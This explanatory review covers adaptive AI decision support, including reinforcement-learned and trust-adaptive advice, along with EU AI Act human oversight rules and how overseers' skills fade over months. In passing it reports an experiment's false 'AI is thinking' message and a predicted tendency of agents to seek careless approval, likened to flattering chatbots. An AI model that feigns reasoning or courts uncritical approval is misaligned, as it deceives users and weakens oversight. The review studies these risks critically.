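In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a system to choose which form of help to give each person on each question. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from past results which action earns the most reward in each situation.

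Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For a cook who wanted to become more flexible, for example, pilates and yoga were better than running and skipping. The better set was always more suitable in at least one of four respects: the person's goal, the intensity of the exercise, its safety, or a medical condition.

The researchers had to define what the program knew, what it could do and what counted as success:

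- **State:** the program knew which ground the question turned on and whether the AI was right. It also knew whether the person had scored above 60% on earlier questions of that kind, how they had done on three opening questions, and whether they were high or low in "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy thinking. These five facts give 64 possible states.
- **Actions:** it could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.
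- **Reward:** it earned a mixture of success now and success later.

reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answer a question of the same kind correctly without help. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much weight learning gets.

The training data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions with forms of help that the researchers had assigned largely at random. From these answers, the program estimated the value *Q* of each action in each state by repeating this update:

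new Q = Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − Q)

The part in brackets is a prediction error and α is a learning rate, so the program learned about people much as Li and Steyvers describe people learning about an AI. γ determines how much later questions count. To optimise accuracy, the researchers set λ and γ to 0, so the program selected only for the help that produced the most right answers immediately. To optimise learning, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99.

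They then tested the system in two experiments with 316 and 964 new people. In the first, the only fixed design was a recommendation with an explanation on every question. The second added a design that always gave the explanation alone. The table compares the system optimised for each outcome with the best fixed design for that outcome.

| Experiment | Need for cognition | Outcome | Adaptive system | Best fixed design |
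|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Accuracy with help | 75% | 67% |
| 1 | Low | Accuracy with help | 70% | 65% |
| 2 | High | Accuracy with help | 75% | 69% |
| 2 | Low | Accuracy with help | 77% | 70% |
| 1 | High | Later score without help | 61% | 63% |
| 1 | Low | Later score without help | 66% | 64% |
| 2 | High | Later score without help | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | Low | Later score without help | 62% | 66% |

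The adaptive system reliably improved accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. None of the differences in learning was distinguishable from chance.

The improvement in accuracy is not good evidence for adapting to the person, because the program knew whether the AI was right. It tended to show the recommendation when the AI was right and withhold it when the AI was wrong. No real system has this information. A system that knew its recommendation was wrong could recommend the other set of exercises and be right every time. The researchers acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic. They also found that when the program optimised accuracy, the forms of help it chose did not differ reliably between people high and low in need for cognition.

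Suppose an AI's advice is right 73% of the time. Suppose also that people are right 60% of the time alone, 85% when they see right advice and 35% when they see wrong advice. If the AI always gives advice, they will be right 71.5% of the time. If it withholds all of its wrong advice and none of its right advice, they will be right 78% of the time, a gain similar to those in the experiments. If it withholds only half of its wrong advice and also a tenth of its right advice, they will be right 73% of the time, and most of the gain disappears.

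Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) says the system improves performance more than any other type of AI support in use today. That claim is too broad, because the experiments included only two fixed designs, and neither asked people to answer first or made them wait.

### For whom did learning improve?

Only people low in need for cognition showed a benefit from the system optimised for learning. In the first experiment, they later scored 66% without help, while people equally low in need for cognition who had used the system optimised for accuracy scored 56%. But people who had seen a recommendation and explanation every time scored 64%, so the learning system hardly improved on ordinary advice. People may instead have learned less from the accuracy system than from ordinary advice.

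The difference between the two systems disappeared in the second experiment, where both groups scored 62%. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had too little practice, because they answered 15 questions with help rather than 21.

People low in need for cognition had their best result with a fixed design. Those who always saw the explanation alone later scored 66%, compared with 58% for those who also saw the recommendation. However, the explanation-only group made more mistakes during practice when the AI was wrong, because its explanations then favoured the worse set of exercises. The evidence that this group learned more is fairly weak, since an overall comparison of all six designs found no reliable difference in learning.

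People high in need for cognition learned about the same amount with every design. They may already have been thinking about whatever they saw.

An adaptive system can only choose among the forms of help its designers give it, so if none of them teaches much, choosing well among them won't help much. Explanation alone was the only form the researchers knew of that had any experimental support for teaching people as they decide.

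The training data did show a useful difference between people. When advice was behind a button, people high in need for cognition clicked the button 52% of the time and the others only 21%, so for many users this design is close to giving no advice at all.

### Explanations that depend on trust

Need for cognition changes little over time, whereas trust can change after every case. *Adjust for Trust* adapted an AI's explanations to each participant's current trust in the AI. The participants were laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. Each answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

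People's trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be wrong. One experiment tried this with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. The table shows cases where people's trust was low or high and their first answer differed from the AI's.

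| Outcome | Ordinary advice | Trust-adaptive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final answers that were right | 58% | 68% |

The benefit across all questions would be smaller, because people often agreed with the AI from the start or had moderate trust in it.

Always showing the same type of explanation worked less well than adapting explanations to the person's trust. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations were less accurate than doctors who saw none. Constant counter-explanations generally helped less than occasional ones, and in one version of the science task they did harm when trust was high. But the paper tested for statistical significance only in comparisons with advice without explanations, and each group had 20 or 30 people. This is reasonable evidence that trust-adaptive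 explanations work better than plain advice, and weaker evidence that they work better than constant explanations.

A fixed pause might work as well. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so some of the explanation's effect may have come from the extra time to think. In another experiment, a ten-second pause after the advice, without any explanation, also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The researchers did not try the pause on every question, so we can't tell whether timing it by trust helped.

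The system also responded to high trust without checking whether it was too high. In most of the experiments, the simulated AIs were right 71% or 64% of the time, while laypeople working alone were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%, so very high trust was usually a mistake. If an AI adviser judged 98% of moles correctly, a dermatologist would have good reason to trust it, and regular counter-explanations might lead her to reject good advice.

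### Can an AI tell how much someone trusts it?

All of these trust-adaptive systems relied on people rating their trust after every question, which few clinics would ask of their doctors. *Adjust for Trust* therefore tested whether a system could infer trust from the interaction alone. One method used the AI's accuracy over the last five questions, and another compared its accuracy with the person's. A third was a simple learning rule:

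new trust = old trust + r × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* is a learning rate. A fourth method gave more weight to outcomes when the AI had been confident, and a fifth used a statistical model to predict each change in trust.

None of the methods worked well. On 900 interactions held back for testing, the simple learning rule's estimates correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings. The best method reached 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Identifying moments of low or high trust was harder still. A method with the best scores in the paper might, for example, find half of the low-trust moments and be wrong about half of the moments it flagged. A system that relied on such a method would often give sceptics no extra support, or give supporting explanations to people who already trusted the AI.

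The simple learning rule started everyone at the same level of trust, so asking people once at the start how much they trust the advice might improve it. More detailed data, such as how long someone looks at the advice, could also help. But trust ratings are an imperfect target, because people often leave them unchanged while learning and may accept advice that they trust less.

### Advising only when it is likely to help

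A system can also adapt by giving advice only on some cases. In 2022, Gali Noti and Yiling Chen tested an adviser that took account of the person's own judgement and gave advice only when the advice was likely to improve the decision. People made better decisions with this adviser than when they received advice on every case. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people and the AI together did better than either alone.

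Noti and Chen also reported that selective advice helped people learn. This is plausible because people practise on the cases without advice, and the advice they do get is more likely to point to a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues' accuracy system also withheld a lot of advice but didn't improve learning. It withheld advice mainly when the AI was wrong, whereas Noti and Chen's adviser aimed to withhold advice that the person didn't need. Withholding advice may therefore help people learn only if they can already manage the cases without advice on their own.

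A fixed rule can be selective too. If every dermatologist in a clinic is good at raised moles and poor at flat ones, the rule can show advice only on flat moles. Personalising helps when people differ in where they need advice. The doctor in the earlier example is right about 90% of raised moles and 50% of flat ones, and her adviser is right about 70% of each. Suppose a colleague has the opposite strengths, the two kinds are equally common, and both doctors follow any advice they see. No shared rule will then raise their average accuracy above 70%, but showing each doctor advice only on the kind she is worse at will raise it to 80%.

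*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called Modiste. As a person works, Modiste tries different forms of support, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts, and learns which works best for that person on each kind of case. In simulations, it beat policies designed for the whole population only for people with certain patterns of expertise. *Adjust for Trust* criticises the approach for assuming that a person's response to a form of support stays the same, when using it may change how much they trust it.

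### Objections to adapting to users

**The system may misjudge the person.** Buçinca and colleagues' program learned from about 3,400 answers, but it had to compare four forms of help in 64 states. It therefore had an average of 13 answers per combination, and about seven when the AI was wrong. With 13 answers, an estimated success rate of 70% is uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. Making estimates for one individual is even harder, because only that person's cases can be used.

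To test whether chance could explain the differences between their two groups, the researchers randomly reassigned people to the groups 1,000 times and retrained the program each time. The forms of help it chose for learning differed between the groups as much as in the real data in only 0.2% of these runs. Need for cognition therefore seemed to affect what the program learned, although adapting to it did not reliably improve learning over a fixed design.

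Designers can limit the harm from bad estimates by starting everyone on the best fixed design and changing it for a person only when that person's results strongly justify it. They can also inspect a policy before anyone uses it if the program learns from existing data, as in this study, rather than by experimenting on users. But with this cautious approach, most people will get the same design for a long time, which reduces the benefit of adapting.

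**Adapting advice requires data about the user.** To adapt help to a dermatologist, a clinic may have to record her mistakes, her trust in the AI and how much she enjoys thinking. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the reinforcement learning paper, warns that employers could use such data to discriminate against workers. It argues that users, rather than managers, should decide what the system tracks and optimises.

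This protects the dermatologist, but a clinic also has good reason to check whether its doctors miss melanomas. It could measure their accuracy openly, as it might without any AI, and withhold data about trust and personality from their managers. The clinic may not need the personality data. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, the clear gains were in accuracy, where the program's choices did not reliably depend on need for cognition.

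**The system may steer people without their knowledge.** For the same mole and the same AI label, it could show one dermatologist reasons to believe the label and another reasons to doubt it, only because their trust in the AI differs. The designer also decides which mistakes matter more. *Adjust for Trust* notes that a company selling an AI to clinicians may worry more about overreliance, because it could be liable for the results. Such a company could encourage doubt even where doubt makes patients worse off.

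One of the paper's experiments shows how easily adaptation can become deception. When trust was low, people saw a message that the AI was thinking for ten seconds, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't help, but a company might be tempted to keep a false message that did help.

A fixed design also steers people. An interface that always shows the AI's answer first encourages people to accept it, even if nobody intended it to. The objection is therefore strongest when the steering is hidden or relies on false information. The paper recommends telling users that the AI models their trust, but its experiments did not test whether the explanations still work when people know why they are seeing them.

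Designers could avoid the problem by asking everyone for their own answer first, then showing them the reasons for and against the AI's answer. This would take longer to read, but the system wouldn't have to estimate anyone's trust. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor *Adjust for Trust* compared an adaptive system with this design. Tim Miller proposed a similar one in 2023, in which the AI presents evidence on both sides instead of a recommendation.

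## How far should oversight rules and systems account for human learning?

A clinic can decide how an AI adviser presents its labels, but the law will soon set minimum standards for how people supervise such systems. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices.

### What Article 14 asks for

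Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that supplies the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The organisation that uses the system then assigns people to oversee it, and the provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
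- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

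These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An adviser that detects melanomas would probably come under the later date. An amending law postponed both dates in July 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a clinic could keep using an older adviser for years without Article 14 applying to it.

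Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether they catch errors. Vicente and Matute note that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills it requires. Rules elsewhere have the same gap. A summary from ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, cites rules in Canada and Washington State that give a person the final decision or the power to change it, and notes that most such policies still focus on the algorithm's properties.

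### Why awareness is the weakest safeguard

Designers can give people information, use one fixed design for everyone, or adapt the system to each person. Making overseers aware of automation bias only gives them information. A dermatologist who knows that people rely too much on AI still doesn't know which labels are wrong. Suppose an AI labels 90 of 100 moles correctly, and a reminder leads the dermatologist to reject one in ten of the labels she would have accepted. If she can't tell which labels are doubtful, she will reject, on average, nine correct labels for every wrong one.

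The warnings that Vicente and Matute tested reduced the bias people picked up from an AI, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a general warning may achieve little when people work with AI agents. Thirty-six programmers worked on six tasks with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code, but only 10 programmers fixed the first hidden defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

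Some people knowingly skip checks. In interviews with 12 AI users, one called this "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness.

Awareness also doesn't remove the causes of poor oversight. Errors stay rare, skills still fade without practice, and a doctor still gets no laboratory result for a mole she didn't biopsy. Article 14 does allow stronger measures, because it lets providers build safeguards into the system. A provider could, for example, have the system withhold its advice until the doctor has given her own answer. But the article doesn't specify how a provider should choose between such a safeguard and a paragraph in the manual. The Act's separate duty to promote "AI literacy" won't fill that gap. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu doesn't require organisations to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

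### Can people do what the rules expect?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they assume abilities people don't have. In Green's view, this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A government agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility if that person fails to do so.

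Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm for a decision, to justify that use and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The evidence that people oversee AI badly is strong, but much of it comes from novices in a single session without feedback, so we can infer less from it about how well people could do after months of practice.

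Other researchers argue that organisations can design oversight and test it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways it can do so:

- **Handover:** the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection:** the person notices bad output and decides whether to override it.
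- **Synergy:** the person overrides bad output and leaves good output alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either could alone.

A clinic has to know which of these it is testing. A dermatologist who rejected every label from the adviser would catch all its errors and pass a test of error detection, but she would also make the adviser useless.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. Article 14 covers power and information in some detail, but it addresses self-control only through awareness of automation bias and doesn't address the overseer's incentives. If a clinic judges its doctors by how many moles they assess in a day, a doctor who stops to question a label is rated lower. *Data Governance for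 Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding an AI should not harm a person's career in this way, and that training should include cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

Green wants evidence that oversight works, as do Gaube and colleagues, but they disagree about what should happen until that evidence exists. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, which is reasonable for an agency deciding who gets welfare payments but could do harm where existing human decisions are worse than the algorithm's. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether oversight meets legal requirements is difficult, because regulators have no agreed way to turn those requirements into measurements. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, so providers have little evidence from real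 workplaces on which to base a design.

### Does supervising AI agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people supervise AI agents, the less able they become to do it. The evidence varies widely across the several steps of their argument.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Shown for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
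| People stop reading what they approve | Users' accounts and companies' descriptions of approval fatigue | Yes, but mostly through reports |
| People use shortcuts, such as assuming that code which passes its tests is correct | Research on experienced developers | Yes |
| People lose track of what the system is doing | Decades of research on automation, plus some developers' accounts | Partly |
| People lose skill and judgement | Research on other automation and on chatbots | No, inferred |
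| Careless approvals teach later agents to seek careless approval | An analogy with chatbots that learn to flatter users | No, predicted |

Some of the evidence for the fourth step is weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but this doesn't show that they had become worse at checking a chatbot's work. The fall in Polish doctors' detection rates is more relevant, although their AI only marked possible polyps on a screen. To establish the whole claim, researchers would have to measure how well the same people oversee agents before and after months of supervising them.

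People can improve over a single session. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers saw how their first three solutions had performed and then did three more tasks. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Everyone received this feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice alone. The second round also repeated the order of correct code, hidden defects and visible failures, which some programmers may have noticed.

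After the agent visibly failed, programmers may have stayed alert only until its next success. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came straight after the failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the pattern is uncertain.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that agents act, whereas search engines return results for people to evaluate, and that agents' abilities are changing too fast for people to keep up. Research on updates strengthens the second point, because an update can move an AI's errors to cases where users have learned to trust it. An overseer who has learned one version's weaknesses may have to learn them again for the next version.

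Their proposals for developers include asking users for their own view before showing them the agent's, grouping related actions so that people can review them together, and having software do the checks that need no judgement. At important moments, an agent could ask the user what evidence would change their mind.

Employers would have staff regularly work without AI, teach them which errors to expect, and schedule breaks and shifts. They would not assign anyone to review output that person would benefit from approving, and they would drop targets that reward volume. They could also track whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and plant known errors to see whether staff catch them.

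Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine several of these measures, but they haven't tested any combination. Some measures could also cause problems. For example, they suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, rotation or retraining. An overseer who catches 80% of errors will still miss about one planted error in five, so an employer that acted on every miss would repeatedly interrupt good staff.

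### Rules that preserve skill in aviation

Airlines faced the problem of fading skills long before AI agents existed, because autopilots do most of the flying on most flights. In January 2013, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The alert was only advice, but since March 2019 US rules have required airlines to train pilots in simulators on tasks such as flying slowly by hand and recovering from a stall.

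The effect of the advice is hard to establish because it went to the whole industry at once, leaving no comparison group. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general also reported that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Regulators need records of the practice they recommend to find out whether it works.

Research on pilots suggests which skills need most protection. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

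If the same is true of AI, programmers could keep their ability to write code but lose their ability to work out why a large program is failing. Practice without AI would then have to include diagnosing failures, and an employer couldn't assume that an hour of routine coding a week was enough. Simulators let pilots practise handling rare failures safely, and a clinic could do something similar with old photographs of moles whose laboratory results are known.

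### A test for each cognitive factor

Regulators and designers can't account for everything that affects an overseer. A cognitive factor is worth estimating for each person only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Does it change which design is best?
2. Does it vary between people, or over time, by enough to change that choice?
3. Can anyone measure it well enough to choose correctly?

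If a factor doesn't affect the choice of design, designers can ignore it. If it matters but hardly varies, they can allow for it in one fixed design. If it matters and varies but they can't measure it, they should look for a design that works reasonably well whatever its value.

Learning speed can change which design is best. Suppose a company's reviewers each catch 30% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. The company can give every reviewer 20 practice cases with feedback, or have two reviewers check all code independently. Suppose also that practice can raise a reviewer's detection rate to at most 80%, and that each case closes a share *g* of the remaining gap:

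share caught after *n* practice cases = 80% − 50% × (1 − g)ⁿ

Two untrained reviewers would together catch 51% of the defects (1 − 0.7²).

| Share of the gap closed by each case | One reviewer after 20 practice cases | Two untrained reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 51% |
| 2.7% | 51% | 51% |
| 1% | 39% | 51% |

The company should choose practice if its reviewers close more than about 2.7% of the gap with each case, and a second reviewer if they close less. Practice would still be attractive somewhat below that figure because a second reviewer doubles the cost of every check.

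People probably differ enough in learning speed to affect this choice. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, some people worked out within 50 trials that the AI's confidence was reversed, but others did not. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages show differences in ability, which could exist even if everyone learned at the same speed.

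The main difficulty is measuring how much a reviewer has learned. Suppose the company plants 20 defects in a reviewer's work in January and another 20 in June, and the share she catches rises from 30% to 50%. That rise is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, so she may not have improved at all. Reducing the uncertainty to 10 points would take about 180 planted defects each time. For a team of 30 reviewers, 20 defects per reviewer each time would measure the average improvement to within about 5 points.

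Sensors don't yet solve this problem. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' eye movements, heart rates and typing. Eye movements and heart rates didn't reliably show who would fix a defect. Programmers who fixed one spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading. They also took nearly twice as long over the task, but they would have spent part of that time making the repair.

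In this example, the company can therefore use learning speed to choose a design for a team, but it can't estimate each reviewer's speed. It could instead let each reviewer practise until she catches at least 16 defects in a fresh set of 20, which would give slow learners more practice without needing to estimate their speed. Someone who really catches only half of all defects would pass a single attempt less than 1% of the time. Individual estimates would be more realistic where people make hundreds of judgements and soon learn whether each was right, as a trader making short-term forecasts might.

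### What to measure over months

Someone who passes a test in January may no longer be a good overseer in June. A clinic could track its dermatologists over time with three measures.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Detection of known errors | Plant wrong labels among archived cases in ordinary work, and reveal each one after the doctor has answered |
| Unassisted performance | Have doctors judge archived moles with known results, without the AI |
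| Reliance on right and wrong advice | Record the doctor's first answer, the AI's label and the final answer, then compare them with laboratory results |

Together, the measures help identify the cause of a decline. If a doctor catches fewer planted errors but still does well without the AI, she has probably stopped checking carefully, and more practice at diagnosis may not help. If her unassisted performance falls too, she may be losing skill. If she follows more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, she has come to trust it more without getting better at telling when it is right.

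The clinic should start measuring before it introduces the adviser. Several clinics could also introduce it at different times to separate its effects from those of other changes, such as the changes in patients that complicated the Polish study.

Suppose each doctor in a ten-doctor clinic gets two planted errors and five unassisted cases a week, and each case takes two minutes. That adds 14 minutes a week per doctor, or about 61 hours over six months for the whole clinic, not counting the time spent preparing the cases. Over those six months, each doctor would see 52 planted errors and 130 unassisted cases. If the doctors are right on about 75% of the unassisted cases, the clinic could detect a six-point fall in the team's performance from one half-year to the next, but it couldn't reliably detect such a fall in one doctor.

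Reliance on the adviser's real mistakes is harder to measure. If a doctor sees 100 moles a week and the adviser is wrong about 1% of them, she will see about 26 errors in six months. The clinic will discover some of these errors only if it follows up a random sample of the moles that weren't biopsied, which costs more than planting errors.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. People may then focus on improving their scores. A dermatologist whose pay depended on catching planted errors might learn to recognise the archived photographs and check the real ones no more carefully than before. The clinic could give managers only the team's combined results and let each doctor see her own. But someone would still need to be able to step in if a doctor's results were poor enough to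 put patients at risk.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who check individual outputs from those who look at combined data over days or weeks. A doctor deciding about one mole can't see that her detection rate has been falling since March, but a senior colleague who reviews the records could. The clinic should therefore give somebody that job and the time to do it.

### Taking people out of some decisions

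A person who reviews an AI's output can make it worse. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, she makes the results worse if she overturns more than about one in 200 correct outputs. Even if she overturns fewer, her time may be more useful elsewhere. This calculation counts all errors as equally harmful, but a clinic might accept several unnecessary biopsies to avoid missing one melanoma.

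*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching human involvement to the stakes. People might review overall results for ordinary approvals, monitor a system for exceptions, and personally decide cases that are above a certain value or involve vulnerable people. An AI agent could then edit files in a test copy without asking, but would need approval to delete a customer database. Article 14 seems to allow this. It requires that people can monitor, override and stop a high-risk system, but outside biometric identification it doesn't require them to approve every output.

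There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. As Vicente and Matute note, EU data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a ration shop in India where a system based on Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, denied someone food and no identifiable person was effectively responsible. The person involved has to be able to change the decision, since a clerk with no power to issue the food wouldn't have solved that problem.

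Removing the AI would sometimes be better, as with the biased adviser that Vicente and Matute tested. If a clinic's doctors judge moles on palms and soles better than its AI adviser does, the clinic could switch the adviser off for those moles.

Taking people out of easy decisions also changes what they learn. If the AI adviser handles every obviously benign mole alone, experienced dermatologists will have more time for difficult cases, but trainees will see fewer of the ordinary moles they need to see to learn what a dangerous one looks like. The clinic would have to give some of the easy cases back to trainees and hide the adviser's label until they had answered.
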